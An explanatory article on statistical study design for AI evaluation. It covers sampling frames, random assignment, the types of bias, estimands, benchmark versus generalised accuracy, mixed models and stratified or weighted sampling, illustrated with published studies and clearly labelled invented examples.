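# Study design for evaluating AI systems: sampling, randomisation, validation and the control of bias

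## What study design means for testing AI systems

Study design is the planning researchers do before they analyse data. They decide which question to answer, which cases to include, which treatment each case receives, how to measure the outcome and what to do when an outcome is missing. Statisticians developed most of the methods in the twentieth century for farm trials, censuses and medicine. Anyone who tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system faces the same decisions, whether the system is a classifier that reads X-rays, a language model that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. A poor choice of test cases, running conditions, scoring method or reported figure can make a weak system look strong.

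### A high score from the wrong test cases

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained classifiers to detect infection from the sound of a cough or voice, so that people could screen themselves with a smartphone. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 published papers supporting the idea. In 44 of them, the classifier scored above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

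The team then ran a much larger study as part of the UK government's pandemic response. It collected recordings from 67,842 volunteers with PCR test results, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. When the researchers split these people at random into a training group and a test group, their best classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.846. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen infected person higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one, so guessing would score 0.5.

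The problem was how participants were recruited. Many came through the national testing programme, where the vast majority took a PCR test because they had reported symptoms. As a result, the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among participants. The researchers estimated that it would be 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. A classifier that had learned only to recognise the sound of symptoms would therefore do well on these participants. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people of the same age, gender and reported symptoms, the score fell to 0.619. The random split did not reveal the problem because the training and test groups had been recruited in the same way.

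Matching on symptoms deliberately removes any information about them in the voice recordings. Some of that information is useful, so 0.619 should not be read as the classifier's true accuracy. To see what the tool might add in practice, Coppock and colleagues assembled a test set with roughly the mix of ages, genders and symptoms found in the general population. In the version where 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, audio alone scored 0.733. A model that used only symptoms and demographic details from a short questionnaire scored slightly higher, at 0.757, and adding the audio raised that only a little, to 0.787.

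### Bias and standard error

The fault in the 0.846 figure was bias. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017), a chapter of the handbook that the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane publishes for its reviewers, defines bias as systematic error, which would make the average answer wrong even if researchers repeated the same study many times. Random error makes the results of repeated studies scatter around their average, even when that average is correct. The standard error is the typical size of this scatter. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so quadrupling the number of cases halves it but does not reduce bias.

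In an invented example, a city runs an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits, and it answers 70% of all incoming questions correctly. One evaluator estimates this figure with questions from an online forum, where people ask simpler things. The assistant gets 80% of those right, so the estimate has a bias of 10 percentage points. A second evaluator draws questions at random from the city's records, so that estimate is unbiased. The table gives the typical error of each approach in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

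| Test questions (invented data) | Forum: standard error | Forum: total error | Lottery: total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

Drawing 21 questions by lottery brings the total error down to 10 points, and no number of forum questions brings it below that. The larger forum sample is also more misleading in one respect, because with 10,000 questions the usual 95% interval is so narrow, from about 79% to 81%, that the result looks settled. Faes, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics*, a commentary on medical AI, likewise argue that valid data allow a valid conclusion, while more data only make a possibly biased result more precise.

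The first evaluator cannot see any of this in the results, because the forum data show an 80% success rate and contain nothing that points to 70%. This is why Higgins and colleagues speak of the "risk of bias" in a study. A reader can usually judge whether the design allowed bias, but not how much bias there was.

### Drawing at random and assigning at random

Researchers use the word "random" for two separate procedures. Random sampling uses chance to select which cases enter a study. It supports external validity, the extent to which a result carries over to people, places, times or tasks outside the study. Random assignment uses chance to decide which treatment each case in the study receives. It supports internal validity, which is whether the study's conclusions are correct for the cases and conditions it covered.

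Suppose a company wants to compare two customer-service assistants. It could draw 500 of last month's 40,000 requests by lottery, which would support a conclusion about all of last month's requests. It could then toss a coin for each request to decide which assistant answers it. Any difference in success would come either from the assistants or from chance, and the standard error measures the chance part. If the company tossed the coins but took its 500 requests from its own staff, the comparison would be fair but might not hold for customers. Drawing customer requests by lottery but letting employees pick the assistant would make the comparison unreliable, even though the sample was sound, because employees might send the hard requests to the assistant they trust more.

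A survey experiment selects people at random from a population and then assigns them to treatments at random. *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021) describes it as the gold standard for estimating the effect of a treatment in a target population, but adds that researchers often overlook it and use convenience samples. Random sampling can be expensive, the population may be unknown or hard to reach, and some of the people selected decline to take part. The random split behind the 0.846 figure for COVID-19 neither sampled from a population nor assigned treatments, since it only divided people who had already volunteered.

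Random assignment came out of agriculture. The statistician Ronald Fisher joined Rothamsted, an English research station, in 1919. Fields vary in fertility, so a fertiliser can look effective because it was put on good soil. Experimenters at the time laid out treatments in a regular pattern, such as a chessboard, which kept different treatments close together. *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1996) traces how Fisher came to reject this practice. By 1925 he held that a test of significance is valid only if the soil differences between plots with the same treatment are representative of those between plots with different treatments. Wholly random assignment can guarantee this, unlike any prearranged pattern. Fisher set out the principles more fully in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). He later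 recalled that experimenters had been confusing the aim of making an experiment more precise with that of obtaining a valid estimate of its error. The station's director thought randomisation was impossible in practice but let Fisher try it.

The case for random sampling owes most to Jerzy Neyman. In the 1920s, many statisticians thought it equally good to use purposive selection, where an expert picks a sample that resembles the whole. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) examined a prominent use of purposive selection. Two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had to choose a sample of Italy's 1921 census to keep before the original sheets were destroyed. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample's averages for seven characteristics agreed with the national averages. The averages of other characteristics often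 agreed poorly, and even for the seven, the spread of values in the sample did not match the country's.

Neyman concluded that purposive selection works only under assumptions that nobody can check without an extensive enquiry, whereas a random sample lets a researcher calculate the likely error whatever the population is like. An AI benchmark that its builders have balanced by hand across topics and difficulty levels depends on similar assumptions. Even if it matches real use on those features, it may not match on others.

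Random sampling and random assignment are mathematically close. In a 1923 paper, Neyman treated an experiment as a draw of balls from urns, with one urn per treatment. The results from the plots that receive a fertiliser are then a random sample of the results that all plots would have given with it. Neyman still credited Fisher with the more important step of recognising that an experiment without randomisation has little value. The two men fell out in 1935, and Fienberg and Tanur argue that the quarrel is part of why experiments and surveys became separate fields.

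### Four kinds of bias in a comparison

Bias can still enter a study after its groups have been fairly assigned at random. Higgins and colleagues classify the biases of clinical trials by the stage at which the groups come to differ. The table pairs four of these biases with their counterparts in AI evaluation.

| Bias | In a clinical trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The groups already differ before treatment begins | One model gets easier test cases than the other |
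| Performance | The groups differ in care or attention apart from the treatment | Developers tune the prompts for their own model and run the rival on default settings |
| Detection | Assessors determine outcomes differently in each group | Graders know which model wrote an answer and mark it accordingly |
| Attrition | Patients drop out of the groups at different rates or for different reasons | The evaluator discards runs that crashed, and one system crashes more often |

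Attrition is easy to overlook in tests of AI agents, because discarding a failed run can look like routine data cleaning. In another invented example, agent A finishes 60 of 100 tasks and solves 48 of them, while agent B finishes 95 and solves 57. A leads by 80% to 60% on finished runs, but B leads by 57% to 48% on all tasks. Clinical researchers handle the equivalent problem by analysing every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to. Counting every task does the same for AI agents, and it suits cases where a crash would leave a real user with nothing. If the evaluator's own equipment caused the crashes, counting them would be unfair to A, and the remedy is to rerun those tasks.

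The term "selection bias" has more than one meaning. EUPATI's glossary entry *Selection Bias*, written for patients who take part in medical research, gives the meaning in the table but notes that people also use the term for a study group that differs from the general population. That is a threat to external validity, and it is closer to what went wrong with the COVID-19 recordings. Cochrane has since dropped the term, partly because researchers used the older labels in different ways. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version of Cochrane's tool, which instead refers to bias arising from the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, measurement of the outcome and missing outcome data. Both sets of terms are still in use, and each also has a category for researchers who report only the more favourable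 of their results.

### The statisticians' case against current practice

These methods are well established, but AI research may still need reminding of them. An empirical study runs from the research question through design and analysis to interpretation. Friedrich, Antes and colleagues argue in *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (2020; published in a journal in 2021) that AI projects often put their effort into the analysis and give the other stages less attention or none.

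Part of the reason is where the data come from. Traditional researchers choose what to measure based on their question, then collect that data. AI developers more often start with data collected for another purpose, such as hospital billing records, or with whatever was available, such as answers from people who happened to visit a website. They then rely on the algorithm to find what matters.

Friedrich and colleagues name three things that statistics can contribute at the design stage:

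- Bias reduction, through methods such as random assignment, blinding (keeping people unaware of who received what) and stratification (handling subgroups separately).
- Validation, including the staged testing that medical diagnostics go through. Many AI systems never reach the final stage, a test on outside data, because their developers have replaced the algorithm by then.
- Representativeness, through survey sampling. Size is no substitute for it, and the authors cite Google Flu Trends and the Apple Heart Study as large datasets that fell short.

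The paper argues from examples and does not count how many AI studies neglect design, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Machine learning also has its own design habits, notably shared benchmarks and test data held back from training. These make systems easier to compare and can expose a model that has only memorised its training cases. The paper's criticism still holds when the training and test data share a flaw, as in the COVID-19 study, because these habits do not protect against that.

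In March 2026, the Royal Statistical Society, the British professional body for statisticians, extended the criticism to language models in *AI is Statistics*, calling their evaluation "fragmented, model dependent and inadequate". The Society describes benchmarks as narrow and unlike the tasks people use the systems for, and the test datasets as unrepresentative. It also objects to single accuracy figures with no measure of uncertainty, and to one-off checks before release, which cannot account for later changes to a system. Its example from public policy is live face recognition, where performance claims sometimes lack details of sampling, confidence intervals or results for different demographic groups.

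This policy paper gives little data to support its general verdict, but its recommendations are more specific. The society wants government to fund new statistical methods for evaluating AI, and regulators to adopt a common framework that requires uncertainty estimates, subgroup analysis and robustness tests. It also wants public bodies that deploy AI to publish statistical evidence of the AI's performance, including its limitations. It recommends that anyone who deploys AI where the stakes are high should check whether the system is working on data similar to its training data, and show how it performs when the data shift.

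It is less clear how many new methods this requires. Faes and colleagues suggest that many differences between AI and statistics are superficial and come from terminology and scientific culture. For example, the share of true cases that a test detects is called "sensitivity" in medicine and "recall" in machine learning. A plain two-by-two table of results at a clinically relevant threshold would make many studies comparable. On this view, much of the work is adapting existing methods, and the commentary cites groups that were extending medical reporting guidelines to cover AI. However, the guidelines then in use did not ensure enough detail for others to reproduce an AI method or introduce it safely.

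Faes and colleagues wrote in early 2022 about medical prediction models, which usually give one answer that a later diagnosis can confirm or refute. Established study designs apply to such systems almost unchanged. Large language models raise a problem that sampling and randomisation do not solve, because the data behind them is generally not described publicly, as the Royal Statistical Society observes. An outside evaluator can still choose test cases at random and assign them fairly. But for high-stakes uses the society recommends comparing the data a system is used on with its training data, and usually only the developer has the information needed to do this.

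## Stating what the evaluation is to estimate

The question "is the model good at X?" leaves most of an evaluation undecided, including which version of the model to test, whose questions to use, and what counts as a correct answer. Statisticians settle these points before collecting data by defining an estimand, the exact quantity a study is to estimate.

Bias is defined only relative to an estimand. In the previous section's invented example, the forum score of the city's assistant was a biased estimate of its accuracy on all incoming questions but a sound estimate of its accuracy on forum questions.

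### From a question to an estimand

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts international guidelines on defining estimands in clinical trials for use in machine learning. In this framework, the evaluator first states the purpose of the evaluation and the system under study, then specifies the population, how to obtain the data and handle problems such as missing labels, the metric for each case, and how to combine the results. The table applies a similar list to the city's assistant, which the city is now thinking of replacing.

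| Part of the estimand | The city's decision (invented example) |
|---|---|
| System and version | The new assistant as of 1 March, with its language model, instructions and search tool |
| Settings | One attempt per question, with the time limit and temperature that residents would get |
| Target population | All benefits questions that residents send through the city's website in March |
| Outcome | Whether a benefits officer marks the answer correct against written criteria, with no answer counting as wrong |
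| Comparison | The current assistant, on the same questions |
| Summary measure | The difference between the two percentages of correct answers |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. The rule about missing answers belongs in the estimand because it changes the quantity being estimated, just as counting crashed runs reversed the ranking of the two invented agents in the previous section.

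### How the choices change the result

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that a row on an agent leaderboard describes a language model together with its prompts, tools, stopping rule and budget. To support a claim about the model alone, an evaluator would have to run several models in several configurations of these other components.

A model's name may not identify what the evaluator tested. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models can change while the version name stays the same. They cite a check of papers from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, but only five sets of materials were complete enough to run, and none of those five fully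 reproduced the original results.

The number of attempts allowed per task also matters. On the agent benchmark tau2-bench, Huang found that scores were 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points higher when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded than when only one attempt was allowed. The four-attempt score suits a user who can check four answers and keep the best one, but it overstates what a user gets from a single attempt.

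The definition of success can change which system ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, another benchmark that Huang examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first according to human experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first according to labels from an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini.

The choice of target population can also change which model ranks higher. Binette and Reiter report how two small language models performed on a benchmark of following formatting instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama therefore scores higher overall if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the mix, and Mistral scores higher if they make up less. Describing the target only as "format following" doesn't determine which model is better, because it leaves the mix of easy and hard questions unspecified.

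Changing the population sometimes makes little difference. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reanalysed results for 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The leading model scored 79.7% with equal weight on every subject, 79.6% with equal weight on every question, and 77.6% with double weight on 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The ranking of the models was the same under all three weightings.

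An evaluation needs a stated estimand even when its sample is random. Binette and Reiter compared two models that group photographs by person, using 400 photographs of 40 people. They scored the models with the F-score, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. On the full set, one model scored 0.87 and the other 0.73. They then simulated an evaluator who labels the photographs of 10 people chosen at random. The weaker model's average score rose to 0.90, and it came out ahead 66% of the time. With fewer people, there are fewer chances to confuse one person with another, so true matches were a much larger share of the pairs in the sample than in the full set. The evaluator sampled people at random but estimated performance on a small collection, which is a different quantity from performance on a large one.

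### These questions, or the larger set they stand for

Benchmark reports often do not say which questions the target population includes. A score of 70% could be the accuracy on the test's own questions, or an estimate of the accuracy on all the similar questions that might have been on it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released their report as AI 800-3 in February 2026.

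Both quantities usually have the same estimate, the average score. They differ in their standard errors, because a language model's results vary in two ways. It finds some questions harder than others, and it may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The between-question variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question. The within-question variance measures how much its score varies across runs of the same question, averaged over the questions. If an evaluator runs *n* questions *K* times each, the variance of the average score is:

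- for benchmark accuracy, within / (*nK*)
- for generalised accuracy, (between + within / *K*) / *n*

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula for generalised accuracy by assuming that the questions are independent random draws from a larger set. The formula for benchmark accuracy has no between-question term because anyone who repeated the test would use the same questions.

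Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, with a between-question variance of 0.12 and a within-question variance of 0.09.

| Runs per question (invented data) | Total runs | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |

Ten runs per question cut the standard error of benchmark accuracy by two thirds, but cut that of generalised accuracy by only about a fifth, to 2.5 points. Further runs could not bring it below 2.4 points, because rerunning a question gives no information about questions outside the test. An evaluator could reach the same 2.5 points with about a sixth of the runs by adding new questions, for a total of 326, and running each question once.

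The formula from the previous section, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a standard error of 3.2 points here. With one run per question, that is right for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. If each question is run ten times, it is a mistake to treat the 2,000 answers as independent. The formula then gives 1.0 point, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and far too small for generalised accuracy.

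Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer checking whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed set of tests. A claim that one model is better at science than another requires generalised accuracy, because it covers questions beyond those in the test. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, lets evaluators choose either measure but asks them to state which they are using. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

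Huang compared every pair among the top ten entries on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, using intervals that allowed for the choice of tasks. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the interval included zero or the gap was under 2 points. The published order still correctly shows which entry solved more of the 500 tasks.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the within-question variance, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, but the setting changes the system under test and can increase the between-question variance, which rerunning the questions cannot reduce. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance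 above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This triples the between-question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Other parts of the test, such as prompt wording and the judge that marks the answers, can also be treated as fixed or variable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much each part contributed to the variance of an average score. On MMLU, which has an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% and prompt wording for 2.7%. On 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8%, and disagreement between judges over particular responses added 16.7%. Adding judges would therefore improve the safety estimate more than adding questions.

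These shares depend on which alternatives the evaluator allows. Messing's prompt variants had to keep the task and answer format the same. Earlier work that Messing cites found that formatting choices alone could change accuracy by up to 76 points.

### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues also propose a different way to estimate generalised accuracy, the generalised linear mixed model. Researchers in other fields use such models widely, but AI evaluators seldom do. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that

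log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The evaluator estimates a separate ability for each language model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a single distribution, usually a bell curve. The word "mixed" refers to this combination of fixed and random terms.

The team fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower intervals.

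The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the simple version above, question difficulty must roughly follow the assumed distribution, and a question that is hard for one language model must be equally hard, relative to ability, for the others. The interval may be too narrow if a few questions are far harder than a bell curve predicts, or if some models were exposed to the answers. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data, and NIST suggests that such checks can expose faults in the benchmark. The plain average with a suitable standard error is safer when the mixed model fits badly.

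Mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 language models than physics or biology questions. Questions that their writers had labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or suitable for experts had about the same median difficulty for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for language models, or the labels were inaccurate even for people. In both cases, using the labels to balance a test for difficulty would have achieved little.

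An average score can hide useful information about how results vary. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid, the language models scored about 83%. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question than those on the logic problems, but less when a model repeated the same question. According to the variance formulas, an evaluator would gain more from new questions on the table task and more from repeated runs on the logic task.

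### Whether the score measures the ability in its name

A precise estimate of generalised accuracy can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is whether a score measures the ability or property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well language-model benchmarks support claims of construct validity.

The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

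| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or property they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used random or stratified sampling to choose test items | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness", which researchers understand in different ways.

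Bean and colleagues also state that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items were easy to get. Their detailed results suggest a higher total, since they list 12.3% that used convenience sampling alone and another 27.0% that combined it with other methods. As an example of the risk, they describe a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles large numbers.

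Two reviewers coded the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and it gives little-used and famous benchmarks equal weight. It is therefore more informative about how researchers build benchmarks than about the scores people rely on most.

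Other evidence shows that a broad name can mislead. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 sets of benchmarks for items relevant to a given use. The tool found far more programming items in Python than in Go, so a score for "programming" may mostly measure skill in Python. Model rankings also changed between sets of items on the same subject. Some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came almost last when they had to complete a passage instead.

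Narrowing the claim can be enough to fix the problem. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but they ask for more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

### The objection that nobody drew the questions

The formula for generalised accuracy assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger set. Most benchmarks do not meet this assumption, because experts wrote the questions or researchers collected them from exams and websites. Miller describes the larger set as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". If it does not exist, it is unclear what generalised accuracy measures.

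Berk and Freedman make the general case against this kind of reasoning in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2001), which is about research on crime. Researchers with a convenience sample often imagine a population from which it could have been randomly drawn. This is circular, because the population is defined as whatever would make the sample random. Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They accept that a researcher can treat the data in hand as the whole population, but then the researcher can't draw conclusions about anyone else. In AI evaluation, this means reporting only accuracy on the benchmark itself.

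Some evaluators limit their claims to the tasks they test. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring AI systems that businesses use, defines its estimand as the performance of one fully specified system on a locked bank of tasks. It makes no claim about businesses' actual tasks. This is consistent, but few people consult a benchmark because they care about its particular tasks.

The larger set can be all the questions that the same process of writing and selection would produce, even if no list of them exists. *Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations* (Sterba, 2009) traces this approach to Fisher, who allowed inference from non-random samples under certain conditions. The researcher must state a model of how the results arise and assume a distribution for the variation it leaves unexplained. That assumption must be reasonable given how the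 sample came about, and the model must account for any groups or unequal chances of selection.

If a benchmark has several questions about each passage, the questions are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

Evaluators can also test whether results carry over to new data by building another test set in the same way. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for two image-classification benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell significantly on the new images, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. The researchers concluded that accuracy was highly sensitive to small details of how people had selected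 and cleaned the images.

The ImageNet result supports part of the reply. A process that researchers can repeat is not imaginary, and the ranking of the models carried over. But the standard error of generalised accuracy covers only the chance involved in drawing questions from one process, not the effect of small differences between that process and the next team's attempt to copy it. In this case, those differences lowered the scores.

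Generalised accuracy therefore has a clear meaning when the benchmark's makers describe how they produced the questions in enough detail for others to produce more. Without such a description, the data support only a claim about benchmark accuracy. Neither quantity is accuracy in real use, because users' requests may arise from a different process than the benchmark questions did. Sterba notes that Fisher's approach gives no statistical basis for generalising from a non-random sample to a particular finite population, such as the benefits questions a city receives in March. To generalise to such a population, Berk and Freedman recommend using a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection, whenever possible.

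## Drawing test cases that represent the intended use

A probability sample is one way to make test cases reflect real use. Researchers more often say they want a "representative" sample, but they use this word for several different things, each of which supports a different conclusion.

### What "representative" can mean

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller traced the uses of the word "representative" in four papers in 1979 and 1980. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies their list to machine learning. One use is as praise, when someone calls data representative without giving a reason. The paper gives an example from a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. The makers of a dataset of time-sensitive questions had sampled passages from Wikipedia and called the result "representative of all the possible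 temporal-sensitive information".

Three other meanings matter more to an evaluator. The table applies them to the city's benefits assistant from the earlier examples.

| Meaning | How the city would choose questions | What the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature | Match March's mix of topics, lengths and languages | An estimate of overall accuracy, if the chosen questions are otherwise no easier or harder than the rest |
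| Coverage | Include every type of question, however rare | Findings about which types the assistant fails on, but no overall accuracy |
| Known chance of selection | Draw questions by lottery from March's records | An estimate of overall accuracy, with a standard error |

Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted a sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, explain that nobody can fully achieve this, because a perfect miniature would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables, and no one can check them all. Even a few variables are difficult to handle together. When researchers tried in 2020 to balance the demographics of the people pictured in ImageNet, they could balance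 only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few images.

Matching works well when the matched feature closely predicts the outcome. In an example that Chasalow and Levy repeat, a researcher who wants the average length of people's right arms can pick people whose left arms are close to the average length. AI evaluators have weaker predictors. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested three predictors of whether Microsoft's phi-4 would answer a question correctly. The strongest was the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly, which had a correlation of 0.61 with phi-4's results.

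Coverage requires at least one case from each relevant part of the population, in any proportion. It is useful for finding failures. A test with ten questions about each of 50 rare emergencies may reveal a dangerous gap, but its average score does not estimate how often the assistant is right in ordinary use.

The third meaning comes from Neyman's 1934 paper, which, as Chasalow and Levy point out, applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. A single random draw can produce an unusual sample, but the method gives the right answer on average, even for features that nobody has measured. The statistician Margaret Hogg argued that a match on features a researcher can check is evidence of a match on the others only if the sample is random.

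### Building the list and finding its gaps

The estimand already names the target population. The next step is to build a sampling frame, the actual list or stream from which the evaluator draws cases. For the city this might be the website's log of March questions. The evaluator should then write down how the log differs from the target population:

- The log may lack some questions, such as those that residents sent during an outage or later asked the city to delete.
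- It may contain entries that don't belong, such as staff tests, spam and accidental repeats.
- It leaves out people who phone the benefits office. This matters if the city wants a conclusion about everyone who needs advice.
- It ends in March, so it has no questions about a benefit that starts in April.

Random sampling from the log does not close these gaps, because questions missing from the log cannot be selected. The evaluator can repair the log, add a second source such as phone call transcripts, or limit the conclusion to what the log covers. A 2019 paper on clinical AI, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard discuss, suggested that each healthcare provider put together its own test set to compare algorithms on cases from the population it serves.

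Teams that monitor a live system often have no sampling frame and grade whatever reaches them. Kawano and colleagues observe that a conversation may reach a human grader because a user complained, a filter flagged it or a reviewer noticed it. The result is usually not a probability sample, since nobody knows each conversation's chance of being reviewed.

Cases can also drop out after the draw. Some residents may refuse to let an officer read their questions, and survey researchers regard this kind of non-response as a substantial source of error. Replacing the lost questions with others that are easier to obtain hides the problem. It is better to report how many selected questions the evaluator could not grade, and why.

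### Simple random, stratified and clustered samples

In simple random sampling, every possible set of *n* cases from the frame has the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws cases at random from each one. In cluster sampling, the evaluator draws whole groups, such as conversations, at random and tests every case in them.

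Suppose the March log holds 10,000 questions, 9,000 in English and 1,000 in other languages. The assistant answers 80% of the English questions correctly and 50% of the others, or 77% overall. The city can grade only 200 answers.

| Design (invented data) | Graded: English / other | Standard error, overall | Standard error, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 180 / 20 | 3.0 points | About 11 points |
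| Stratified, in proportion | 180 / 20 | 2.9 points | 11 points |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 100 / 100 | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a proof that stratified sampling always has a lower variance than simple random sampling, especially when the strata are very different. The result holds for the second row but not the third, so it depends on giving each stratum its proportional share. Even with proportional shares, the gain here is small. The main reason to stratify in this example is to learn more about the smaller group, though doing so makes the overall figure less precise.

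Cluster sampling saves effort when a grader must read a whole conversation to judge any answer in it. But answers in the same conversation, like answers about the same benchmark passage, are not independent. If each conversation has *m* questions and results within a conversation have correlation *r*, the variance is about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be under simple random sampling. With four questions per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1.9. The standard error for 200 questions rises from 3.0 to 4.1 points, so the city would need about 380 questions to get back to 3.0.

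### Correcting for unequal chances

The third design in the table gives questions in other languages a much higher chance of selection. The assistant gets 80 of the 100 English questions right and 50 of the others, so the plain average is 65%, well below the true 77%. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator that corrects for this:

estimate = (1/*N*) × sum of (*y*/*π*) over the sampled cases

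Here *N* is the number of cases in the frame, *y* is the outcome for a case (1 if correct and 0 if not) and *π* is its chance of being sampled. Each sampled case therefore represents 1/*π* cases in the frame.

| Group (invented data) | In the log | Graded | Each stands for | Correct | Estimated correct in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 7,200 |
| Other languages | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
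| Total | 10,000 | 200 | | 130 | 7,700 |

The estimate is 7,700 out of 10,000, or 77%. It matches the log exactly only because the invented sample has the same success rates as the log, but the estimator is right on average for any data. A case enters the sample with probability *π* and contributes *y*/*π* when it does, so its average contribution over many repeated samples is *y*.

The method requires each case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study predicting suicide attempts that used a survey of US adults. The survey deliberately oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, and the analysis then weighted the answers back to national proportions. The sample could therefore support national estimates even though its makeup differed from the population's. Kawano and colleagues report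 that Pinterest uses an estimator of this kind to monitor its traffic.

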